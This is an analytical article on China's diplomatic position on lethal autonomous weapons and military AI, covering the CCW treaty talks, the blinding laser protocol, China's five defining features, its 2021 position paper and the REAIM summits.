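# China's position on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

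## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons and how China entered them

Since December 2016 China has said that it supports a legally binding instrument (a treaty or a protocol to one) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The term refers to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but China uses it more narrowly. In 2018 it listed five features that define such a weapon, and critics say that hardly any real weapon has all five. China would prohibit the use of these weapons but not their development, and it wants governments to agree on the rules by consensus in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons.

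### Weapons that select their own targets

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. Its crew launches it toward an area, where it circles and searches for a target. In some models a person watches the video and picks the target, while in others the onboard sensors look for a signature, such as the emissions of an air-defense radar, and the munition dives on whatever matches. In *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Davis, Boulanin and colleagues listed some loitering munitions, missile-defense weapons and sentry guns among systems already in use in 2016 that could select and attack targets once someone had activated them. Diplomats in the early talks left all of these aside to discuss more futuristic weapons.

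The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which conducts the talks, produced a provisional definition much later. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group added the reservation that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both duties call for judgment about conditions at a particular moment. A crew may launch a radar-seeking munition when the hillside around the radar is empty, but a bus may stop there twenty minutes later. If nobody is watching, nobody can judge whether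 destroying the radar would justify the harm to the passengers. It is also unclear whether the crew, the commander who ordered the launch, or the company that wrote the software should answer for the deaths. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it.

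### The 1980 convention and the ban on blinding lasers

The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is a framework treaty whose main text sets general rules on membership and procedure. The rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, can accept others later, and is bound only by those it has accepted. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must follow it only toward each other.

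Some of the convention's protocols have been accepted more widely than others. Of the 126 parties to the convention that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted in July 2023, 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants. The UN's treaty record now lists 128 parties to the convention. China signed it in 1981, complaining that it had no means of verifying violations, and ratified it the next year. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting describes the country as a party to all five protocols.

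Any party may propose a new protocol, but the parties decide by consensus. A single government can therefore stop an agreement, as ABC News explained in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia used that power in November 2026 to block formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

The parties have nonetheless once banned a weapon before any army used it, and China later chose that protocol, on blinding lasers, as its model. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts its history. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring laser attacks on people illegal. Few governments took an interest, since most thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings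 between 1989 and 1991 and lobbied for a ban. As late as January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol. It was the only delegation at the preparatory talks to do so, but under the consensus rule a single objection could block agreement.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometer away. These weapons made indifference to blinding lasers harder to defend. The Pentagon reversed its position three weeks before the conference opened, after pressure from members of Congress and a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch.

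China had expressed no opinion on a laser ban, and other delegations did not know whether it would support one. At the first session, its representative said China was ready to negotiate. China later opposed a German draft aimed at orders to blind people, because the wording would not have covered a soldier who blinded an enemy on his own initiative. The parties adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

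Negotiators reached agreement by keeping the ban narrow. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean designed exclusively for blinding, while the United States held that blinding could be just one of the weapon's functions. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the broader meaning into the text. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of these lasers. Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states may therefore still develop and stockpile blinding lasers. The protocol gives no one the authority to inspect those stocks.

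### From informal meetings to eleven principles

CCW parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 meeting recommended that the Review Conference, where parties review the treaty every five years, might replace these meetings with a GGE. All parties can take part in such a group, and observer states and non-governmental organizations can attend. Agreeing on the recommendation took several rounds of bargaining, and Davis and colleagues, who attended, report that China and Russia voiced the strongest doubts about the format. Russia called a GGE premature because nobody had agreed on what the weapons were. *Moving forward in 2016*, a review of the year by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, lists only Russia as explicitly refusing a GGE. Russia relented in December, and the parties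 gave the new group ten days of meetings for 2017.

Because money ran short, the group met for only five days that year, in November. It had ten days in 2018. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) describes how the Indian chair tried to get around the dispute over definitions by offering four approaches to characterizing the weapons, one of which considered their desirable and undesirable consequences. None won general agreement, and the dispute resumed. For a separate discussion of the human role, the chair set out when people could exercise control: during research and development, in testing, at activation, and while the weapon operates. Governments broadly agreed that humans should keep control, but not on how much or on whether existing law already required it.

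The states put the points they could accept into a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted the list in November 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the text in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command. States should review new weapons for legality, assess and reduce risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. They should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, avoid describing it in human terms, and avoid hampering its peaceful uses. Another principle is that the CCW is an appropriate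 framework for this work. The principle added in 2019 is that interaction between humans and machines, which may take different forms at different stages, should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful.

None of the eleven principles prohibits or defines a weapon. The group also adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could endorse them all and still oppose a treaty. The wording on human involvement was also unsettled. The United States, which prefers "human judgment", insisted that the group delete "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. France and Germany later presented the principles elsewhere as a political declaration. Article 36, an advocacy group named after the weapons-review rule, criticized this reframing.

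### Who wants a treaty, and where else states can act

By 2018 governments were divided among four options. Boulanin and colleagues counted 28 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, which the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also wanted. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which would state shared commitments without creating legal duties. A third option was to improve national weapons reviews and exchange good practice. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States leaned toward doing nothing new, arguing that humanitarian law already applied in full and that further steps would be "premature". The same options were still under discussion in 2021, when the group again failed to reach consensus on conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

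Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law is clear enough. Russia and the United States argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could improve compliance by making force more precise. Brazil replied that they would weaken the idea of accountability, which depends on people answering for their own choices. Both claims could be true of the same weapon, which might kill fewer bystanders than an artillery shell even though no person had chosen the particular target. National weapons reviews do not obviously fill that gap. Austria pointed out that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they do little to produce a common standard.

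Governments that cannot get past the consensus rule in Geneva can go elsewhere, but the resulting texts have less legal force. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the resolution records a political view and binds no one. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. In October 2026 it adopted one on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments have also held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the UN since 2023. Each state decides whether to endorse the summit statement, and those that do take on no legal obligation. Any participating government can block a CCW protocol, but not a resolution or a summit statement, and a protocol binds only the governments that accept it. China clearly prefers the CCW.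 The 2019 principles call it "an appropriate framework", while China's 2025 paper calls it "the most appropriate forum".

### China's paper of December 2016

China first set out a national position in its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It called a definition the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. Governments would have to settle how to measure levels of autonomy, and how autonomy differs from automation and remote control. They should also separate offensive from defensive uses and lethal from non-lethal ones. China wanted a strict definition of the human role, and it rejected both "human judgement", the American term, and "meaningful human control", the term campaigners favored, as too vague. That was a reasonable complaint, since governments were still arguing over both phrases three years later. But China offered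 no wording of its own, and a demand to settle definitions first can also hold up negotiations indefinitely. Russia and the United States used much the same argument in 2018 against starting negotiations.

China's legal position was closer to that of the states that wanted a ban. It accepted in principle that humanitarian law should govern these weapons, but gave reasons to doubt that this would be enough. It doubted that such a weapon could distinguish civilians from combatants, and said that the weapon could not make proportionate decisions and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for its use. It considered national weapons reviews helpful, but said that they varied from state to state and that their findings were not binding. Austria raised a similar objection in 2019. China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, "similar to the Protocol on Blinding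 Laser Weapons". It called on governments to exercise caution until they found a solution, above all where civilians were at risk. China also saw a military use for the weapons in areas under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, but expected them to lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent.

Human Rights Watch had compared the autonomous weapons talks with those on blinding lasers before China did, citing the lasers as an example of states acting before a weapon spread. But autonomous weapons are harder to define. Blinding lasers have one distinctive physical effect, and negotiators in 1995 still argued over a single adverb. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and many existing weapons already have some of it, as the Russian delegation stressed in 2019. The laser protocol also does not restrict development or production, which suits a state that wants to keep its research options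 open.

The paper stood out because China was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to argue that autonomous weapons required new international law. France, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the new GGE but proposed mainly that states share good practice and make their weapons reviews more transparent, while Russia had resisted the group itself. Campaigners welcomed the Chinese statement without counting it as support for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) names Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela as the five states that joined the list of ban supporters that week. China had asked for binding rules on use but did not specify what they should forbid or which weapons they should cover until April 2018, when it published the five features and called for a ban.

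## Which weapons China would ban, and why only their use

### A paper and a statement in the same week

China published the five features and called for a ban on separate occasions, within days of each other. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists China as a speaker on definitions on 9 April and on policy options on 13 April. Its diplomats read out the five features on 9 April, as Pytlak recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3* (2018). The features were also in a position paper that China had submitted for the session. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military strategy at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reported in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that this paper did not support a treaty and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability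 of general legal norms". That was less than the binding protocol China had backed in 2016.

On the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation called for a ban, saying that China wished to negotiate and conclude a CCW protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti to its list of governments calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. When the campaign asked the Chinese diplomats what their ban would cover, they said China supported banning use, but not development or production, according to *Report on Activities*, the campaign coordinator's account of the session (Wareham, 2018). The campaign repeated this answer to the whole meeting that day, in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2018) published.

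The "use only" limit of 2018 is therefore known from campaigners' notes of a reply. The campaigners had little reason to invent it, since it made their most powerful new supporter look less committed. It also fits China's 2016 paper, which likewise mentioned only use.

### The five features

Lethality means that the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. A reconnaissance drone does not meet this criterion, even if it flies itself. Pytlak reported that Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada thought the word "lethal" unhelpful. The ICRC said that the use of force was a better concept and closer to existing law.

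China defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task", which is much stricter than the usual meaning. As Kania pointed out, even limited human involvement would take a weapon out of the category. It is unclear whether the order to launch counts as involvement, but if it does, no weapon that a soldier launches could qualify.

Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that can be recalled by a signal would not meet this criterion, and on Kania's reading, neither would one with a failsafe that shuts it down when it malfunctions.

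Indiscriminate effect means the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". An army could hardly use such a weapon lawfully even without a new treaty.

Evolution means the weapon learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected. This is the hardest feature to check, because an inspector would need to know what the designers had expected. China later acknowledged part of the problem and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

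### The 2022 division into unacceptable and acceptable systems

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), circulated in July and issued as a UN document in August, proposed that governments prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It described the unacceptable weapons by the five features, almost word for word. For these weapons, China suggested a legal instrument modeled on the blinding laser protocol.

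China said an acceptable system could be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China wanted governments to train the people who develop and use such weapons, show more self-restraint in research, and keep humans involved throughout a weapon's life cycle. Each country would choose its own measures to suit its "national situation". Governments could also exchange case studies and perhaps agree on ethical norms. China proposed no new binding rule for acceptable systems, which would include nearly everything armies now operate.

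China proposed a legal instrument for systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four would fall outside the ban. The paper is less clear on this than critics tend to suggest, because the paragraph before says that the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five. That could be read as an open list, on which two or three features, or a sixth not yet named, might be enough. China plainly did not mean that any single feature would be enough, since one of the five is lethality and every armed system with some autonomy would then be unacceptable. The open-ended wording leaves governments free to add features, but adding one as a further requirement would make the ban even narrower.

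China's two categories also leave a gap. A weapon that attacks only tanks but that nobody can switch off does not count as unacceptable, because it is not indiscriminate and so lacks one of the five features. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China did not explain what governments should do about such a weapon.

### Three weapons and the five features

The table applies the test to a loitering munition that its crew can recall, an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles, and a swarm of learning drones that nobody can recall.

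| Feature | Recallable loitering munition | Automatic ship-defense gun | Learning swarm without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, if no one approves the target | Arguable in automatic mode | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | Only if it attacks regardless of target |
| Evolution | No | No | Only if it learns in use, beyond expectations |
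| Within China's proposed ban? | No | No | Only if both conditions hold |

The loitering munition carries a warhead, and if its sensors select the radar while nobody watches, it may also count as autonomous. But its crew can call it back, which alone puts it outside the ban. It also looks for one kind of signal instead of attacking anything it finds, and its software does not change in flight. It might still kill the passengers of a bus parked beside the radar, but China's scheme leaves that risk to existing law and the measures each country chooses.

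The ship's gun fires at whatever approaches at the speed and angle of a missile. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018) records that delegates discussed whether such guns belonged in the talks. The gun is lethal, because it could kill the crew of an aircraft that it mistook for a missile. In automatic mode it fires without waiting for approval, but sailors supervise it, which probably disqualifies it as autonomous in China's strict sense. It would fall outside China's definition anyway, because sailors can switch it off, it follows fixed parameters, and it does not learn. China also wanted the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, defensive from offensive ones, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people, and a gun that shoots down missiles would fall into the less worrying category each time.

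The swarm comes closest to falling under China's ban. It is lethal, no person takes part after launch, and no one can stop it. But the ban would apply only if the drones also attacked whoever they met and developed abilities in the field that their makers had not foreseen. A swarm restricted to a list of targets, such as armored vehicles, would be exempt, as would one that did all its learning in the laboratory and ran fixed software after launch. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

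### What a ban on use leaves free

Under a ban on use alone, a government could research, manufacture and store these weapons and sell them abroad. Other governments would have no legal grounds to object as the stocks grew, and a country losing a war would have the weapons at hand when it was most tempted to use them.

The blinding laser protocol goes a little further by also forbidding transfers. On a strict reading of what the Chinese diplomats told the campaign in 2018, China's ban would have been weaker than the protocol China cited as a model, because exports would have stayed legal. In 2022, China instead proposed to "prohibit such weapons systems" and did not mention a limit to use. If China meant governments to copy the laser protocol closely, the ban would cover only use and transfers. But China did not specify in the paper which acts it wanted to prohibit.

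One reason China has given for keeping the ban narrow is that the technology has civilian uses. In the 2018 paper, as Kania quotes it, China warned against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". In 2022 it added that broader talks on technology with both civilian and military uses would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. Other governments had similar worries. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts heard in 2018 that regulation should not hold back new civilian technology.

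Another reason is national defense. China described an attack as a chain of steps, from observation through decision to action, and argued that a machine can perform some of them without causing indiscriminate harm. It therefore said a general ban might weaken a country's "legitimate defense capabilities" for no humanitarian gain. China also argued that autonomous weapons depend less on people, adapt better to a changing battlefield and are more likely to survive there. It said military AI could also reduce casualties among soldiers and help protect civilians. In its paper for the 2025 CCW meeting, China again asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

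These reasons support a narrow definition better than they support a ban on use alone. The same image-recognition research can serve a delivery robot or a missile, so a treaty against the research would hurt both. But a finished weapon that carries a warhead, cannot be switched off and attacks indiscriminately has no civilian use, and a ban on producing it would not affect the delivery robot. The campaign's 2018 statement, published by Human Rights Watch, offered a way to protect civilian research. The treaty would define the weapons by what they do when they select and attack targets, and would not cover autonomy in other functions. The defense argument has a similar weakness. China wants to keep weapons that people can control, and a ban on producing weapons with all five features would not affect those. A more practical objection is that inspectors would struggle to verify a production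 ban, since much of what separates a banned weapon from a permitted one is software. The blinding laser protocol leaves out production for the same reason, but China did not raise this objection in its 2022 paper.

### What China's military is developing

On the day China called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took the coincidence as a sign that the diplomacy would not stop China from building such weapons. The contest was consistent with the proposed ban, though, because the delegation had excluded development from it.

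The contest shows what the air force wanted, but not that anyone had built a working weapon. The same caution applies to manufacturers' claims. In a survey of Chinese weapons, Kania (2020) found heavy investment in robotics, swarms and machine learning, and progress in systems "described or advertised" as autonomous or "intelligentized", the Chinese military's word for equipment that uses AI. These built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles. She cautioned that the systems' sophistication was hard to evaluate and that their levels of autonomy might differ widely. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself can truthfully be called "autonomous" even if a person chooses every target. China relied on this distinction in its 2022 paper, which said that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raised no humanitarian concern.

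More recent assessments are confident that China is moving toward autonomous weapons but give few details. Human Rights Watch placed China among the nations most advanced in pursuing them. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China was developing many of the autonomous capabilities that its definition leaves out. He did not name a Chinese weapon or describe a trial in which one selected and struck a target without an operator. He also noted that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons. There is good evidence that China is investing in autonomy and advertising it, but much weaker evidence about what its weapons can do without an operator.

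### Whether the ban would cost China anything

Armies already use weapons they cannot call back, such as ordinary artillery shells. The most common criticism, that China would give up nothing because no army would want a weapon it cannot stop, is therefore too strong as a claim about the third feature alone. A radio link that lets a crew recall a drone also gives the enemy something to jam. A contributor to the online discussion *China's position on autonomous weapons* said that such links are harder to maintain over long distances, especially if satellites came under attack in a war over Taiwan. A commander in that war might well accept drones that could not be recalled.

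The criticism is much stronger against the five features together. A weapon that attacks regardless of target and develops in ways its makers did not foresee could attack the army that launched it. Kania wrote that China's military, with its centralized command culture, hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, let alone machines, and she thought it unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found that human control led by the Communist Party is a defining principle in Chinese official, military and academic writing, which fits Kania's account. If both accounts are right, China's ban covers a weapon that its military would have refused anyway.

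Kania called China's position one of "strategic ambiguity". She suggested that it could let China side with the governments that wanted a ban, keep its freedom to develop weapons, and perhaps put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue. She also suggested a link to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's practice of using law to constrain and discredit an opponent, but she had no direct evidence of what Chinese officials intended. Her best evidence is a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This is a broader concept than LAWS, but the entry shows that China's military could describe such weapons without requiring that they be unstoppable or indiscriminate. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also found strategic ambiguity in the Chinese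 debate, which they see as a way of balancing international cooperation against national security.

Mako was more concerned with the weapons that would remain legal. In his Lieber Institute analysis, he argued that a system could lack one of the five features and still fail to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded street. It would also be harder to establish who was responsible for the deaths if a person had supervised the system without approving each target. Mako considered China's position comfortable and nearly risk-free, and he found that the test had not changed through the 2025 talks. He was right that the ban requires all five features, but he passed over how much China asks of acceptable systems, at least on paper. A weapon that cannot reliably distinguish civilians would not meet the 2022 description of an acceptable system, although that safeguard is weak because each government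 would judge its own weapons.

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, called the threshold "extremely high", but the delegates they interviewed expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in countries such as the United States. This answers only part of the objection, because such a weapon would have the second feature in China's definition and perhaps the third, but could still discriminate between targets and run on fixed software.

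A better defense is that major powers might accept a narrow ban when they would reject a broad one, as they did with blinding lasers. Several powers held views close to China's in April 2018. Russia said that a definition could not include existing highly automated systems, while France and the United Kingdom said that LAWS did not yet exist, according to Pytlak. A treaty against a weapon that nobody has would not require any of them to disarm. It could establish the principle that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and governments might widen it later. Kania saw a danger that such a treaty would implicitly legitimize every autonomous weapon it did not cover.

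So far the narrow definition has not persuaded those powers. Wareham recorded that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiations on new law at the session where China presented its features. They objected to any new treaty, so a narrower one held little appeal for them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later attached its own conditions, publishing a statement in October 2025 that supported negotiations only "when the conditions are mature" and after governments had agreed on what the weapons were and what the rules should cover. The GGE's provisional definition of 2025 did not require that the weapons be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

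## Military AI in general: the 2021 position paper and the REAIM summits

### Uses of AI where a person still fires

Most military uses of AI fall outside both China's definition of LAWS and the broader one under discussion in Geneva, because a person still decides whether to fire. A program may search phone records and drone footage and give an officer a list of forty buildings to attack. If she has ten seconds for each and cannot tell why the program chose it, her approval adds little. Intelligence analysts can use similar software, and a commander may receive its errors as facts about where the enemy is. A president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons might still act on a false warning from a system that misread a satellite image.

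Diplomats were slow to take up these uses. The Stockholm institute SIPRI dates the change to 2023, when governments realized that AI could affect peace and security in many ways besides autonomous weapons. New forums then opened, including the REAIM summits, and the CCW was no longer the only place where governments discussed military AI. China had raised these wider uses earlier, though at a CCW meeting.

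### The eight points of December 2021

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the country's first position paper on regulating military AI at the Sixth Review Conference on 13 December 2021, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from CNA, a US research organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has eight points.

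On strategic security, China's 2021 position paper calls on governments to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". A government would have to hold back once its lead became too large, but China did not say how large a lead is too large. Rivals can see some of what a country buys and deploys, but not whether it is seeking an absolute advantage or an ordinary one. On military policy, the paper says governments should not use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. An invasion is easy to observe, but the UN Charter already prohibits aggression with or without AI, and governments are unlikely to agree on what counts as hegemony.

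The point on law and ethics would require a government to ensure that new weapons comply with humanitarian law, to reduce civilian casualties, and to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which each country or region sets for itself. In practice this means a national weapons review, and outsiders seldom learn its conclusions.

China's most concrete demand, made under technological security, is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that governments must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. An army would need a working link to each weapon and a command that stops it. An inspector with access to the weapon could test that command, but a software update might remove it the next day. China proposed no inspections and did not explain which systems were "relevant". Some Chinese military writers wanted something different. In the same weeks, CNA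 summarized an article from a military website which argued that drones at sea should be able to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. Nobody could suspend such a drone while the link was down. The same point in China's paper also asks governments to make AI more reliable, protect its data and restrict military use of that data. Checking whether they had done so would require test results and records that armies keep secret.

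On research and development, China asked governments to show self-restraint, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life cycle, train operators and make a human ultimately accountable. A government could publish its training rules and say who is accountable, but outsiders could not see whether its laboratories showed restraint. On risk management, China asked for "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning stricter rules for more dangerous uses. It also asked governments to avoid using immature technology and to limit its spread. Other countries could read the published rules and watch some arms exports, but could not tell whether an army followed the rules in the field.

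Compliance with the last two points, on rule-making and cooperation, is easier to check because attendance at talks is public, as are most export controls and sanctions. The paper calls on governments to negotiate in forums open to all and work toward a "universal international regime". It also calls on developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and on everyone to remove "man-made barriers" to technology. These demands fell largely on governments other than China's. Three days before Li presented the paper, the US Treasury sanctioned SenseTime, China's largest AI company.

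The 2021 position paper does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although China had called for one in 2018. It also doesn't propose a method of verification, define human control or mention nuclear command. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and complained that it did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets. This overlooks the paper's demand for human control, which would restrict such machines if it were binding. Because it is not, a government could endorse all eight points without changing a single program. The same article quoted an analyst, Megha Pardhi, who thought China wanted to look responsible and might fear that it could not catch up with its rivals. A country with that fear would have good reason to argue against absolute military advantage.

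In China's defense, the paper was an opening proposal. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported that Li presented it as a call for international rules. A government that wants others to negotiate may sensibly leave the details open. That defense was fair in 2021, but it would be more convincing if China had since filled in some of the details.

### What China has said since

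In November 2022 China followed with a second paper on the ethics of AI in general. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI’s Military Applications* (2022) lists its main requests: clear responsibilities for everyone involved with AI, better data, and a prohibition on uses of AI that violate laws, ethics or standards. This prohibition adds little because it covers only what other rules already forbid. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI systems should stay under human control and suggested a study of AI's effects on conflict, according to a summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

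China gave the UN its fullest statement since its 2021 paper in April 2025. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) introduced a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI" and promised further exchanges on what that meant. It also proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, the nearest thing to a new mechanism in any of these statements, though each country would write its own laws "based on their national conditions". It left out several of the firmer requests from 2021: that people be able to suspend weapons at any time, that governments restrain their research and avoid premature use, and that the use of military data be restricted. These omissions may not be a retreat, because China cited the 2021 paper with approval and the new document is shorter.

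In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called military AI an "irreversible trend". Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he also wanted weapons to remain under human control "at all times". China has called for human control from the first paper to the most recent statement, but these texts still don't explain what such control consists of or how one government could check another's.

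### The Hague, February 2023

China endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea organized and which took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. The call to action (REAIM, 2023) is addressed to companies and universities as well as governments. Its endorsers undertake to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI, and they recognize the need for safeguards, human oversight and trained personnel. It invites governments to write national strategies. It also warns that adopting AI too late may put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it before enough testing may cause accidental harm.

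The list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 entries, including China and the United States. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* noted that Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council missing. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, told reporters that the text allowed states to develop whatever they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) carried her criticism alongside China's statement.

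That statement came from Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands. He opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and objected to barriers in science and technology. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, he also wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. China was therefore already favoring the UN and complaining about technology controls when it endorsed the REAIM text.

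The United States used the same summit to launch its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is separate from the REAIM texts and also not binding. The news site Breaking Defense, in written questions to the State Department (2023), described it as covering every military use of AI and adding specific practices, such as review by senior officials. The declaration called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law instead. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was slightly more favorable, but the association's experts also considered the declaration an inadequate response to autonomous weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state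 for arms control, said any interested country could join.

### Seoul, September 2024

More than 90 states sent representatives to the second summit, and 61 supported its Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". The blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific than the earlier text, though not on every subject.

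| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Same, and nobody can transfer responsibility to machines |
| Human role | Safeguards and human oversight | "Appropriate human involvement", including judgment and control over the use of force |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control and involvement in actions that inform or carry out decisions on nuclear use |
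| Testing | Warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Further talks on testing, validation and national oversight |
| Legal review of weapons | No specific clause | Encouragement to develop review procedures and share good practice |
| Data | Governance from the early design phase | Further discussion of governance |
| Spread of the technology | No specific clause | Controls to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors", without limiting fair access for non-military uses |
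| Other initiatives | General recognition, without names | Names the US declaration, the GGE and the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons |

Some of these changes can hardly explain China's answer. China had accepted in 2019 that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and in 2025 it proposed risk-based testing itself. The clause on data is weaker than the earlier one. The clause on "irresponsible actors" is a more likely reason, because a government could cite it to justify the export controls China opposes, even with the promise of fair access. China may also have disliked the mention of the US declaration, but the same paragraph names the GGE, China's preferred forum, and endorsers would only be acknowledging these efforts. China had rejected the term "human judgement" as vague in 2016, although "human oversight" in the 2023 text was no clearer.

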